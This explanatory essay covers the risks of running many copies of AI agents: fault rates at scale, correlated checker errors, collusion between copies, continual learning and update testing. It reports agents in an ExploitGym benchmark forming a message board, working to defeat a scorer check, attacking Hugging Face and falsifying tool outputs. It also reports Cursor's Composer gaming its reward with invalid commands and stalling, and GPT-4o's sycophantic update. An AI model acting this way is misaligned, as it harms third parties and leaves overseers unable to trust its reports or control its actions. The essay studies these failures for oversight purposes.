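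METR's review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), doesn't show outsiders how much of the acceleration came from the agents, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster.

### What more copies cannot do

One reason for the gap between headcount and progress is that some work can't be split. Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from a faster model, limits the gain from more copies in the same way. If a fraction $s$ of a job has to happen in sequence and $N$ copies share the rest evenly, the job finishes

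$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/N}$$

times as fast. Take a job that one copy would finish in ten hours, of which 10%, or one hour, is sequential:

| Copies | Time to finish | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 hours | 1 |
| 10 | 1 h 54 min | 5.3 times |
| 100 | 1 h 5 min | 9.2 times |
| 1,000 | Just over 1 hour | 9.9 times |
| No limit | 1 hour | 10 times |

The first ten copies save eight hours, and the next 990 save less than one. A faster model could also shorten the last hour, but only if the model does that part of the job. At Anthropic it often doesn't, and The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the new bottleneck there.

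Amdahl's law limits how soon one job can finish, but not how many separate jobs can run at once. A company with a thousand unrelated bugs can put an agent on each. Supervisors therefore have more work to check as the number of copies grows, even when no single project finishes sooner. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a similar increase at GitHub, which recorded about 1 billion commits (saved changes to code) in all of 2025 and was handling 275 million a week by mid-2026. People made many of those, but Claude Code alone accounted for 2.6 million public commits a week.

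Cost also limits how many copies can run, though less than it limits the number of human staff. Epoch AI estimates that an hour of debugging by a software engineer costs $50 to $100, while GPT-5 could do the same task for $1 to $10, if it can do it at all. That estimate assumes a price of $10 per million tokens, at which the full 19 trillion tokens a day would cost $190 million. Hardly any customer could afford that many copies, but a company that runs its own models pays only for the chips and power.

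In Dean's forecast for late 2027, a leading company uses only 6% of its computing to run research agents. It uses 22% to generate training data, 20% for training, 13% to serve customers, 4% for monitoring, and most of the rest for experiments. The company chooses this split, and if it stopped everything else, it could run almost 17 times as many agents on the same chips. A safety case that relies on there being few copies should therefore specify who can change the allocation.

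Running more copies can help with tasks that the model sometimes completes, but not with tasks that it can't do. If one copy has a 20% chance of success, ten independent attempts raise the chance to 89%, provided that someone or something can recognise the right answer among the ten. Extra attempts could help GPT-5 with the third of METR's longer tasks on which it was inconsistent, but probably not with the third that it failed every time. This is why Epoch stresses that 7 million digital workers could not do the jobs of 7 million employees.

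### One permission, thirty thousand holders

A permission in an agent's settings applies to every copy that runs with those settings, unlike a company credit card given to one employee, which only that person can misuse. If the settings let an agent spend up to $50 without approval, and 30,000 copies each spend $50 once, the company has spent $1.5 million that nobody approved. A per-agent limit doesn't cap the total, so the company needs a limit on spending across all copies.

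Permission to start sub-agents needs more care than other permissions because it multiplies their effect. If an agent may start ten sub-agents, each of those may start ten more, and those may do the same, one approval can result in 1,111 copies, including the first. Every copy can do whatever the first could unless the software narrows the permissions at each step.

Running many copies at once also makes rare faults routine. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions in August 2026. Spread across 30,000 agents, that is about 1,100 decisions per agent per day, or one every 80 seconds. If an agent does something seriously wrong once in a million decisions, someone using a single agent continuously would see the fault about once in two and a half years, and might reasonably call the system safe. Across the whole platform, the fault would occur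 about 32 times a day.

Testing before release is unlikely to reveal such a fault. A test of 100,000 decisions has a 10% chance of including even one case. To have a 95% chance, testers would need about 3 million decisions, which a single agent would take more than seven years to make. The 30,000 agents make that many in a little over two hours, so the first people to see the fault will probably be those who run the system at full scale. (The average rate is the same whether the faults arrive singly or in bursts, but copies with identical weights may well make the same mistake at the same time.)

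Anthropic reports that its monitor, which checks every action before the agent carries it out, blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August. At that rate, a single agent is blocked about once every six weeks, but the whole platform had around 21,000 blocks that month, or nearly 700 a day. The number of faults may differ, because some blocked actions were presumably harmless and the count leaves out any harmful ones that the monitor let through.

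Large organisations also see one-in-a-million mistakes, but a bank takes years to hire 30,000 people and can repair its procedures as they fail. A company with enough chips can go from 30 agents to 30,000 in an afternoon. At the rates above, a fault that had turned up once a month would then turn up every 45 minutes.

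## What copies of one model do together

Copies of one model have the same weights, so copies that work from similar text tend to go wrong in similar ways. If a company runs 30,000 copies and one misreads an instruction, the others may be less likely to notice than human colleagues, who trained in different places and worry about different things. Copies may also work together unusually easily, because each can read another's notes almost as if it had written them.

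### Correlated failure, coordination and collusion

Correlated failure means that copies make the same mistake without any contact. Suppose 500 copies process a company's invoices, and a supplier writes 03/04 for the third of April. Every copy that handles this supplier may read the date as the fourth of March. Coordination means that copies exchange information and divide the work, for instance by keeping a shared list of suppliers so that each copy looks up only a few. Collusion means that copies cooperate against the overseer's wishes, for instance by using the shared list to steer the copies that audit them away from certain entries.

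An overseer can distinguish correlated failure from cooperation between copies by cutting every channel between them and running the same work again. If the same errors still appear together, the failure was correlated. If the joint result disappears, the copies were cooperating, and the overseer has to read their messages to learn what kind of cooperation it was. It is coordination if the overseer would approve it after reading them, and collusion if the overseer would forbid it.

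| | Does it survive cutting the channels? | Would the overseer approve the exchange? | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated failure | Yes | There is no exchange | Checkers that fail differently |
| Coordination | No | Yes | A readable record of messages |
| Collusion | No | No | Closing or monitoring the channel |

This test doesn't depend on what the agents intend. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, also uses "colluding" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects.

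The test can misclassify copies that favour one another without communicating. A copy that reviews another copy's code may pass a bad line because it would have written the same line itself. It would still pass the line if the channels between copies were cut, so under the test this is correlated failure. The supervisor could then show the reviewer the same code labelled as a person's work. If the verdict changes, the reviewer is being lenient towards copies, which is closer to collusion. In practice, both cases call for a different reviewer.

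### Three checkers that work like one

Suppose an automatic checker misses 10% of faults, and a company has three of them look at everything. A fault gets through only if all three miss it. If their misses are independent, that happens to $0.1^3$, or 0.1%, of faults. If the three are copies of one model with the same instructions, they may all miss the same 10%, in which case the extra two checkers are useless. (Copies don't always give the same answer, because the software picks each token partly at random, so 10% is the upper limit.)

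Most real checkers fall somewhere in between. In a simple model, the checkers behave as one in a share $c$ of cases and independently in the rest. If each of $n$ checkers misses a fraction $p$ of faults, the fraction that gets past all of them is

$$c\,p + (1-c)\,p^{\,n}.$$

Here $c$ is also the correlation between any two checkers' misses. With $p$ at 10%, the results are:

| Correlation $c$ | Missed by three checkers | Missed by ten checkers |
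|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | Almost none |
| 0.1 | 1.09% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 5.05% | 5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

With a correlation of only 0.1, the checkers miss eleven times as many faults as a company would expect if they were independent. Going from three checkers to ten barely helps, because the term $c\,p$ doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. Adding one checker that also misses 10% of faults, but independently of the others, would reduce the share of faults missed from 1.09% to 0.11%.

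### How often different models make the same mistakes

Another company's model is the obvious candidate for such a checker. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how different companies' models are from one another. They collected the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. They left out questions that either model got right because two good models usually agree just by being correct.

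When two models both answered a Helm question wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the models differed from human ratings in correlated ways.

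Switching to another company's model helps less than one might hope. On Helm, having the same developer raised a pair's agreement by about 2 percentage points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more. On the other leaderboard, a shared developer mattered slightly more than accuracy. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between them. The most accurate models, which anybody would want as checkers, also resemble one another most.

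These figures are limited as evidence about review. The random baseline assumes that all wrong answers are equally tempting, but a well-designed wrong answer also attracts many people, who share no weights. The measure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, whereas the formula for checkers requires the rate at which they fail on the same questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) does report shared failures across a full set of questions, and all 37 models it compared failed the same 160 of more than 12,000. Even if every model had failed 70% of the questions, the expected number that all 37 failed would be about 0.02 if their errors were independent. Some of the 160 may be extremely hard or have a wrong answer key, but a panel of all 37 models would still have missed every one.

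When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades were too high for models less accurate than the grader, because shared mistakes counted as correct. They were also too low for more accurate models, which is a problem for a developer who wants an older, better-understood model to supervise a newer one.

Panels of AI judges have since produced similar results. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel was worth 2.0 to 2.4 independent votes, and that the best single judge did better than the panel because the majority vote diluted its answers. The usual formula for the effective number of votes is $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between judges. For nine judges, the reported values imply a correlation between 0.34 and 0.44. At that level, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than three independent ones.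 The study tested whether panels can capture disagreement among people, so the correlation could be lower for clear faults such as a program that crashes.

Nobody has established why models make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points to shared training data, model families and later training. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same errors in language models and in a different kind of AI judge, but could not tell whether they came from shared training or from something else, such as judges applying their instructions too literally. Using a single checker doesn't avoid the problem. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found that one automatic grader's errors were correlated across a group of answers produced together in training, although differences in difficulty between questions could explain part of the pattern.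 Adding graders and taking a majority vote would not fix this correlation.

Correlated failure can also harm people in settings that involve no checking. In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% received none.

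### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an AI can exploit a given weakness in software. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sealed environment, and turned off some of its usual safeguards so the test would show what the models could do. The agents were supposed to have no contact with each other.

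METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reconstructs what happened next. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed other agents using the same internal service for installing software and left a note there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents gained control of parts of the company's production systems and copied private data. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

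Most of the agents that started looking for a way to cheat had impossible tasks and were trying to get a passing score. Within hours they had found a way to produce the expected answer for any task. They held back from relying on it because they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that the scorer would also check their records and disqualify cheats. The agents spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI wasn't running. METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. It infers that the agents' main motive was to learn how the scorer worked, and that finding answers was less important.

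That inference comes from the agents' written reasoning. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping their peers. An AI classified the reasoning, and the investigators had no time to check its work closely. OpenAI's technical report describes the motive more simply, as cheating by looking for solutions. The two motives overlap a good deal. The mistaken belief about the scorer also looks like a correlated failure within a collusion, since a more varied group might have included an agent that doubted the check existed.

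This was collusion by the test above. Together, the agents achieved things that METR thinks even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone, and they often wrote that their actions were out of scope. But some may have taken messages from other agents as instructions. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and it believes the habit carried over to improvised channels.

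The group behaved differently from a human workforce. Agents understood notes that seemed too short to make sense. METR thinks this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models doing similar tasks. The investigators noticed no free-riding, and some agents risked or gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest. One agent sent around a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. But coordination was sometimes poor. One agent announced a risky step, waited about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came.

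Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. METR describes one that declined altogether. It worked out that another agent had probably uploaded malicious data, and wrote that it should avoid this. A different agent continued the attack but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. METR searched only samples of the records for this kind of reasoning, so other agents may also have refused. A refusal had little effect because hundreds of other agents continued.

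Contact between agents made the size of the group so dangerous. If each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of starting such a board, there is a 95% probability that at least one of 30,000 agents will do so. That agent would have been a rare fault if the agents had been isolated, but because they were in contact, a single note led to a group of 1,200. The idea may not even have been rare, since other agents had started a separate board about five hours earlier.

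### Nine days to find the source

The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI made this connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

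OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced odd network activity to an ExploitGym run and learned of a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. In early July, the agents overloaded the shared service and it failed. Responders found that someone had taken over the service. They wiped it and let the tests resume on 7 July, but the agents had a new board by the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents didn't know at the time that the board existed or how much it mattered.

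IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) blames gaps in monitoring and governance, which fits this record. Staff saw several warnings but treated them mostly as software faults. They could have seen the larger pattern only by reading the agents' messages to one another. Reid and colleagues treat a system in which one organisation governs every agent as the simplest of their three settings, because that organisation can reach all of them, but OpenAI was in this position and still took nine days.

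### How far to trust the investigation

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days in total at OpenAI. OpenAI set the period they could examine, and nearly all of their material dates from 7 July or later. The seven questions they agreed on did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

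Critics have objected that an investigation is hardly independent if the company under investigation sets the scope, can redact the result and decides whether the investigators may come back. This is a good objection to the arrangement but a weaker one to the findings. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them more data, which increased the number of agent records from 285 to about 1,300. They also published plenty that embarrassed the company. The restrictions matter most for questions about causes and about how often such things happen, which the investigation can't answer.

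The use of AI in the analysis is a bigger problem. Many of the records ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading without a break would need about 27 working years to get through them. The investigators gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These copies made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading. One copy failed to make clear that an agent had described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as harmless. METR has no specific evidence that its AI analysts lied, but can't rule it out. Using a model from another company would have removed some of this doubt, but probably not all, because different models share many mistakes.

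Some of the records were also unreliable. METR found at least 96 records (about 7%) in which agents had falsified the output of their tools. All the examples it found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two accounts either conflict or refer to different logs.

### Was it just a badly designed test?

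OpenAI attributes the event to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. It has good evidence that the impossible tasks mattered. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. The missing safeguards also mattered. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the instructions and software it uses in its products. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

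But similar behaviour had appeared in May, during training on ordinary tasks. An agent that needed a protein database it couldn't reach left a note asking others to upload it. OpenAI also found that agents' unauthorised communication became more serious during one of the training runs behind the main model. Broken tasks are normal, and OpenAI trains at a scale that makes it hard to ensure every task can be solved as intended. Customers' tasks will also have dead links and missing files.

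The flawed test probably explains why so many agents looked for help at once and why nothing stopped them, but it doesn't explain why they already tended to seek help from other agents. The hundredfold reduction is encouraging, but a large number of agents could offset much of it. If the same reduction applied to starting a message board, the 95% chance in the earlier example would fall to 3% for each launch of 30,000 agents. A company that launched that many every day could still expect a new board about once a month.

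### What identical copies make easier

Uniformity also helped OpenAI contain the incident. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack and locked their weights. If 700 employees had done the same thing, their employer would have had to investigate each one and decide what to do. A single change to the weights, the standing instructions or the monitor can apply to every copy. A fault found in one copy is also evidence about the others, and testers can try to reproduce it in fresh copies as often as they like.

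Even in the hiring example, applicants may benefit on average when firms all use the same model, according to a theoretical argument that Kim and colleagues cite. The argument is that roughly the same number of people get hired, and those who receive offers have more to choose from.

Uniformity also lets developers, in principle, test a model's behaviour once for all its copies, but only if the copies run with the same instructions and software as in the test. Testing one agent at a time would also have missed much of what happened in July, which began when agents found each other. A useful test would run many copies at once, let them communicate, and include a few tasks that they can't complete.

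A recall also reaches only the copies the company knows about. On 29 July, six days after reporting that the whole family was shut down, OpenAI found and shut down another version of the model that had been getting little traffic.

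## Learning that is shared between copies

If a developer can shut down every copy of a model with one change, it can also teach every copy that way. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023) describes how thousands of identical agents can each look at different data and then share what they have learned by averaging the changes to their weights. By contrast, Hinton says, hardware with individual quirks can pass on knowledge only through imitation, "a slow and painful process".

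The method depends on gradients. A gradient shows, for each weight, how a small change would affect the model's error on an example. If $n$ copies start from the same weights $\theta$, and copy $i$ works out a gradient $g_i$ from its own experience, a central server can compute

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i$$

and send the result to all of them ($\eta$ sets the size of the step). A single copy that saw all $n$ examples at once would have taken exactly the same step. If the copies instead take many steps on their own before averaging, they drift apart and the average becomes an approximation.

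Averaging also dilutes rare lessons. If one copy in 500 learns that a supplier puts the day before the month in dates, that lesson makes up only 1/500 of the update, whereas a written note would pass it on in full.

### A million copies for a day

Steinhardt, who credits Hinton with the argument, estimated that at least a million copies of a 2030 model could learn in parallel at human speed. He calculated 1.5 million copies from the training budget and about a million from usage. ChatGPT had about 13 million daily users in January 2023, and each received a few minutes of text, for a total of roughly 50,000 person-days of text a day. A service 20 times as popular would produce a million person-days of text a day. A million days is 2,740 years, which Steinhardt rounds to 2,500 years of learning per day.

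Measured by text alone, this happened about five years early. Epoch AI estimates that ChatGPT generated 16 trillion tokens a day in October 2025. At Steinhardt's estimate of the speed of human thought, that is 22 million days of thinking, or about 60,000 years, every day. But ChatGPT's weights don't change after each conversation, so its copies accumulate plenty of experience without learning from it as they go.

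### When more copies stop helping

The examples that go into one update form a batch. In a small batch, the gradient is mostly noise, and doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress. In a very large batch, the gradient is almost exact and further examples add nothing. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived a formula for the progress from one update with a batch of size $B$:

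$$\Delta L = \frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1 + B_{\text{noise}}/B}$$

The noise scale $B_{\text{noise}}$ is roughly the variance of the gradient across examples divided by the squared size of the average gradient. It predicts the critical batch size, beyond which processing more examples in parallel mostly stops speeding up learning. At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum possible number of examples and twice the minimum possible number of updates.

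If each copy contributes one example per update, the formula gives these shares of the maximum progress:

| Critical batch size | 10,000 copies | 1 million copies | Gain from 100 times the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 71% | 99.6% | 1.4 times |
| 100,000 | 9% | 91% | 10 times |
| 10 million | 0.1% | 9% | 91 times |

McCandlish and colleagues found critical batch sizes ranging from 20 for a simple image model to more than 10 million for agents playing the video game Dota 2. They expected larger values for tasks with rare rewards or long horizons.

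Steinhardt relied on the noise scale when he argued that a million copies could learn efficiently. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured the critical batch size directly, by continuing training from the same point with different batch sizes and seeing where the results got worse. For two small language models, the critical batch size began near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 17 million tokens (4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each). The noise scale had been too low by several orders of magnitude, which makes it an unreliable guide, though the error here favours Steinhardt's argument.

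A million copies working at human speed would produce 17 million tokens in about two seconds. If the same critical size applied to them, the developer would need about 43,000 updates a day to use all their experience efficiently. A single daily update would waste nearly all of it. The developer could split a day's record into many successive updates, but the later ones would learn from the behaviour of a version that earlier updates had already replaced. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, this makes reinforcement learning harder and more likely to push a behaviour too far.

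### A million first days

A larger objection is that a million copies each working for one day don't gain the same experience as one worker would in a 2,500-year career. If each copy manages a building site for a day, none of them finds out whether the foundations it approved survive the winter. A person also chooses what to practise next based on what went wrong last time, while an assistant gets whatever questions its users bring, which may mostly be ones they expect it to answer well.

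If the result of a decision takes time $D$ to arrive, a learner can act, see the result and try again at most $T/D$ times in a period $T$, however many copies there are. In a day, it can complete at most 24 rounds if results take an hour, and none if they take a winter.

The best reply is that copies can start at different stages of a job. On any given day, some building sites are having their foundations laid while others have just been through their second winter. An AI developer that can link old decisions to today's results has something like a cross-section of whole careers. Experience also accumulates, so if a million copies share what they learn, each begins its second day with the experience of a million first days. Parallel practice can teach long sequences of moves, as the Dota agents showed by learning from tens of thousands of games running at once.

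But unlike a game, a building can't be restarted. The cross-section also shows how earlier managers' decisions turned out, which may be little help in judging a strategy that nobody has tried. So although the 2,500 years are a reasonable measure of how many situations the copies could meet in a day, they are a poor measure of how much judgment the copies would gain.

Training on real use has given a similar result. Cursor, the company where Jackson and colleagues work, retrains its coding model Composer on what users do with its output. Each cycle uses billions of tokens. If that means five billion, a cycle contains 19 years of text at human pace, and a day of five-hour cycles contains about 90 years. In a comparison on real users, the retrained model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are smaller than one would expect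 from a programmer with decades of extra experience, though Jackson and colleagues don't say how many cycles they took, and many of the tokens may be code that the model only read.

### Three ways a released system changes

Averaging gradients changes the weights, but a system can also change while its weights stay fixed. It may read notes that earlier copies stored, or someone may give it new tools or instructions.

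| What changes | Who receives the change | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every copy of the new version | Restore the old weights |
| Stored notes | Every copy that reads them | Delete them or restore an earlier set |
| Tools and instructions | Every copy with those settings | Restore the old settings |

Developers have usually updated weights slowly; *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes providers updating them centrally every few weeks or months. Cursor reported in March 2026 that it could release a new version of its model Composer as often as every five hours. The company collects users' reactions, turns them into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and tests whether the model has become worse before releasing it. This is close to what Steinhardt described, but it involves one product, whose feedback usually arrives within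 an hour.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid penalties. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor discovered this through monitoring when the rate of edits fell, which a supervisor could have mistaken for growing caution, and changed the reward.

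Memory has reached far more people. ChatGPT began saving notes on request in April 2024. A year later, it began drawing on past chats through a background process, and OpenAI's *Dreaming* introduced a stronger version of this process in June 2026. What ChatGPT remembers about one user doesn't carry over to other users.

Anthropic's agents can share notes more widely, through files that many agents can read and, with permission, write (Anthropic, *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*). In May 2026 Anthropic added a scheduled process, called dreaming, that looks through past sessions for mistakes and methods shared by several agents. Customers can let it change the notes automatically or review each change first (Anthropic, *New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026). Dreaming was a research preview, and the evidence for its benefits comes from customers' own tests.

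Written notes can greatly change how an agent performs. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested agents that turned feedback on each task into short written lessons. Agents told only whether they had succeeded had a success rate 1.6 times that of agents with a fixed set of documents. With corrections after failures, the rate rose to 2.6 times that of the fixed-document agents. An agent that succeeds 2.6 times as often differs from the one that testers examined, even though its weights are the same. The paper nevertheless lists new safety tests among the drawbacks of updating weights that its method avoids. The notes also worked with other models, so replacing the model doesn't remove what the old one learned.

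New tools and instructions are the most ordinary kind of change and can be just as large. OpenAI reduced break-ins a hundredfold through product instructions and software. Removing these could presumably undo the reduction, and a developer that retests only when the weights change would not detect it.

No learning method is best for everything. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) found that prompt-based methods adapted quickly to each new stage but got worse on later tasks. Reinforcement learning adapted best when facts changed but was sensitive to noisy rewards.

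### What was still research or forecast

Continual learning means adding new knowledge to a model without losing the old. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material quickly damages earlier skills. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which a model kept 19.3% of what it had learned from its first task after five more updates. Mixing in some of the old material raised this to 84.8%. Safety training may be lost in the same way, so testing only new skills isn't enough.

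Other research would make copies differ, so a test of one copy would tell developers less about the rest. In *WASP*, Xie, Liao and colleagues (2026) generate a small set of extra weights for each user from that user's history. A service with 100 million users could then run 100 million slightly different models. Even if all users share one model, the developer has to decide how widely to apply each lesson. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that a single user's reply may justify several changes under different conditions, or none. For example, someone who asks for a shorter email may not want shorter medical advice.

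In late 2026, no general assistant yet pooled the lessons from all its jobs as they happened. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in 2025. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with him and that Amodei was more optimistic. Patel still predicts, in a passage quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, that once someone solves the problem, pooling all copies' experience could bring an "intelligence explosion" without further progress in algorithms. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that models that learn by updating their weights may arrive sooner than people assume, which would undermine safety research that assumes fixed weights.

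### An update that passed its tests

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. Restoring the previous version took 24 hours, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*.

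Users' ratings helped make ChatGPT too flattering. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* describes how a reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down weakened the main reward, which had held flattery in check. ChatGPT's memory strengthened the effect. The usual evaluations and small user trials did not detect the problem. Some experts had felt uneasy about the model's style, but OpenAI had no test for excessive agreeableness and relied on the positive results.

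Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users supply the reward, because users notice bad work. That seems right for broken code, but the argument fails for flattery, which users may enjoy and reward.

### Updated daily, tested quarterly

GPT-4o in ChatGPT received five major updates in about its first year (Willison, 2025), so testers had around ten weeks for each. A model updated every five hours would go through 432 versions in 90 days.

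Suppose a company retrains an assistant every night on users' ratings and runs a full safety evaluation every 90 days. In January, the assistant agrees with 4% of the false claims that testers put to it. Each update raises that rate by 0.1 percentage points, because users rate agreement highly. A nightly check blocks any version whose rate is more than one percentage point higher than the previous night's, so it never blocks an update. By the April evaluation, the assistant agrees with 13% of false claims.

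If the check compared each version with the one from January, it would block the update on the eleventh night, at 5.1%. The limit is the same and only the baseline differs. (The check would need several thousand test questions a night to tell a one-point change from chance.)

A single update can also introduce a sudden fault. If each update has a 0.5% chance of introducing a serious fault that the nightly check misses, the chance of at least one such fault in 90 updates is 36%. The fault would be in use for about 45 days on average before the next full evaluation. If the company has kept every version, it can find the first faulty one in at most seven tests by repeatedly testing the middle version of those that remain. Without the saved versions, it can only guess which night's data caused the fault.

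The company therefore needs to retest whenever behaviour has moved too far from the last fully tested version, as well as on fixed dates. It should also retest when it adds a tool or permission, or changes the reward, as OpenAI did before the GPT-4o failure. How much the weights have changed is a poor trigger. When Liu and colleagues issued new versions of their models' files, test scores fell by about the same amount on average whether 1.2% or 34.6% of the stored values had changed.

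If a company updates a system daily, a full evaluation that takes two weeks would describe a version 14 updates old, unless the company pauses updates during the evaluation. Pausing would also delay repairs.

Being able to undo an update doesn't make the updated model safe. Liu and colleagues designed their method so that a developer can remove an update and recover the released file exactly. They call "loss of certification" the main drawback of learning after release, and they don't claim that the original test results hold for the updated model. In one of their runs, the first update lowered the model's score on a common-sense test by 8.2 points, even though the original file was fully recoverable.

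The company in the example would have to restore the notes as well as the weights. By April, the assistant may have recorded that many users like it to agree with them, and a model restored from January's weights would still be given those notes. Anthropic's shared memory logs which agent and session each note came from and allows earlier versions to be restored. ChatGPT's users have less control. OpenAI warns that the summary they see may leave out details that memory can use, and that choosing "Don't mention this again" doesn't delete the original source.

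## Systems that see, speak and operate software

Logs, stored notes and written reasoning are all text, so a supervisor with enough time can read them. General-purpose systems now also listen, talk, watch video and click through programs on a screen, and some handle data that hardly anyone can read. A system's modalities are the kinds of data it handles. Its interfaces are the channels that connect the model to people or programs, such as a chat window or a phone line. Its actuators are what it uses to change the world, such as a robot's motor or a bank's payment system.

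| Example | Modality | Interface | Actuator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking on the phone | Speech | Phone line | The listener, if they act on what they hear |
| Watching a warehouse | Video | Camera feed | None, unless the system can also lock a door |
| Operating a computer | Images of the screen, text commands | Screen, mouse and keyboard | Any program on the machine |
| Controlling a robot | Camera images, joint positions | The robot's control software | Motors |
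| Designing a protein | Amino-acid sequences, 3D structures | A file | The laboratory that makes the protein |

A system's modality determines who can check its output, its interface determines what it can reach, and its actuator determines how much harm a mistake can do. Each can change without the others. For example, a model that recognises a "Pay" button in a picture can't press it until someone gives the model control of a mouse.

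### How an agent operates a screen

A screen-operating agent works in a loop. Software takes a screenshot and sends it to the model along with the user's request. The model chooses an action, such as clicking a particular point or typing a word. The software carries out the action and takes a new screenshot, and the loop repeats until the model ends it.

An agent can choose the right button and still click in the wrong place. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* describes this as a known weakness of an earlier phone-operating agent, but aim has improved quickly. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right spot on a screen, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 92.7% for Astra and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent may also miss because the screen changes between the screenshot and the click, for instance when a pop-up appears.

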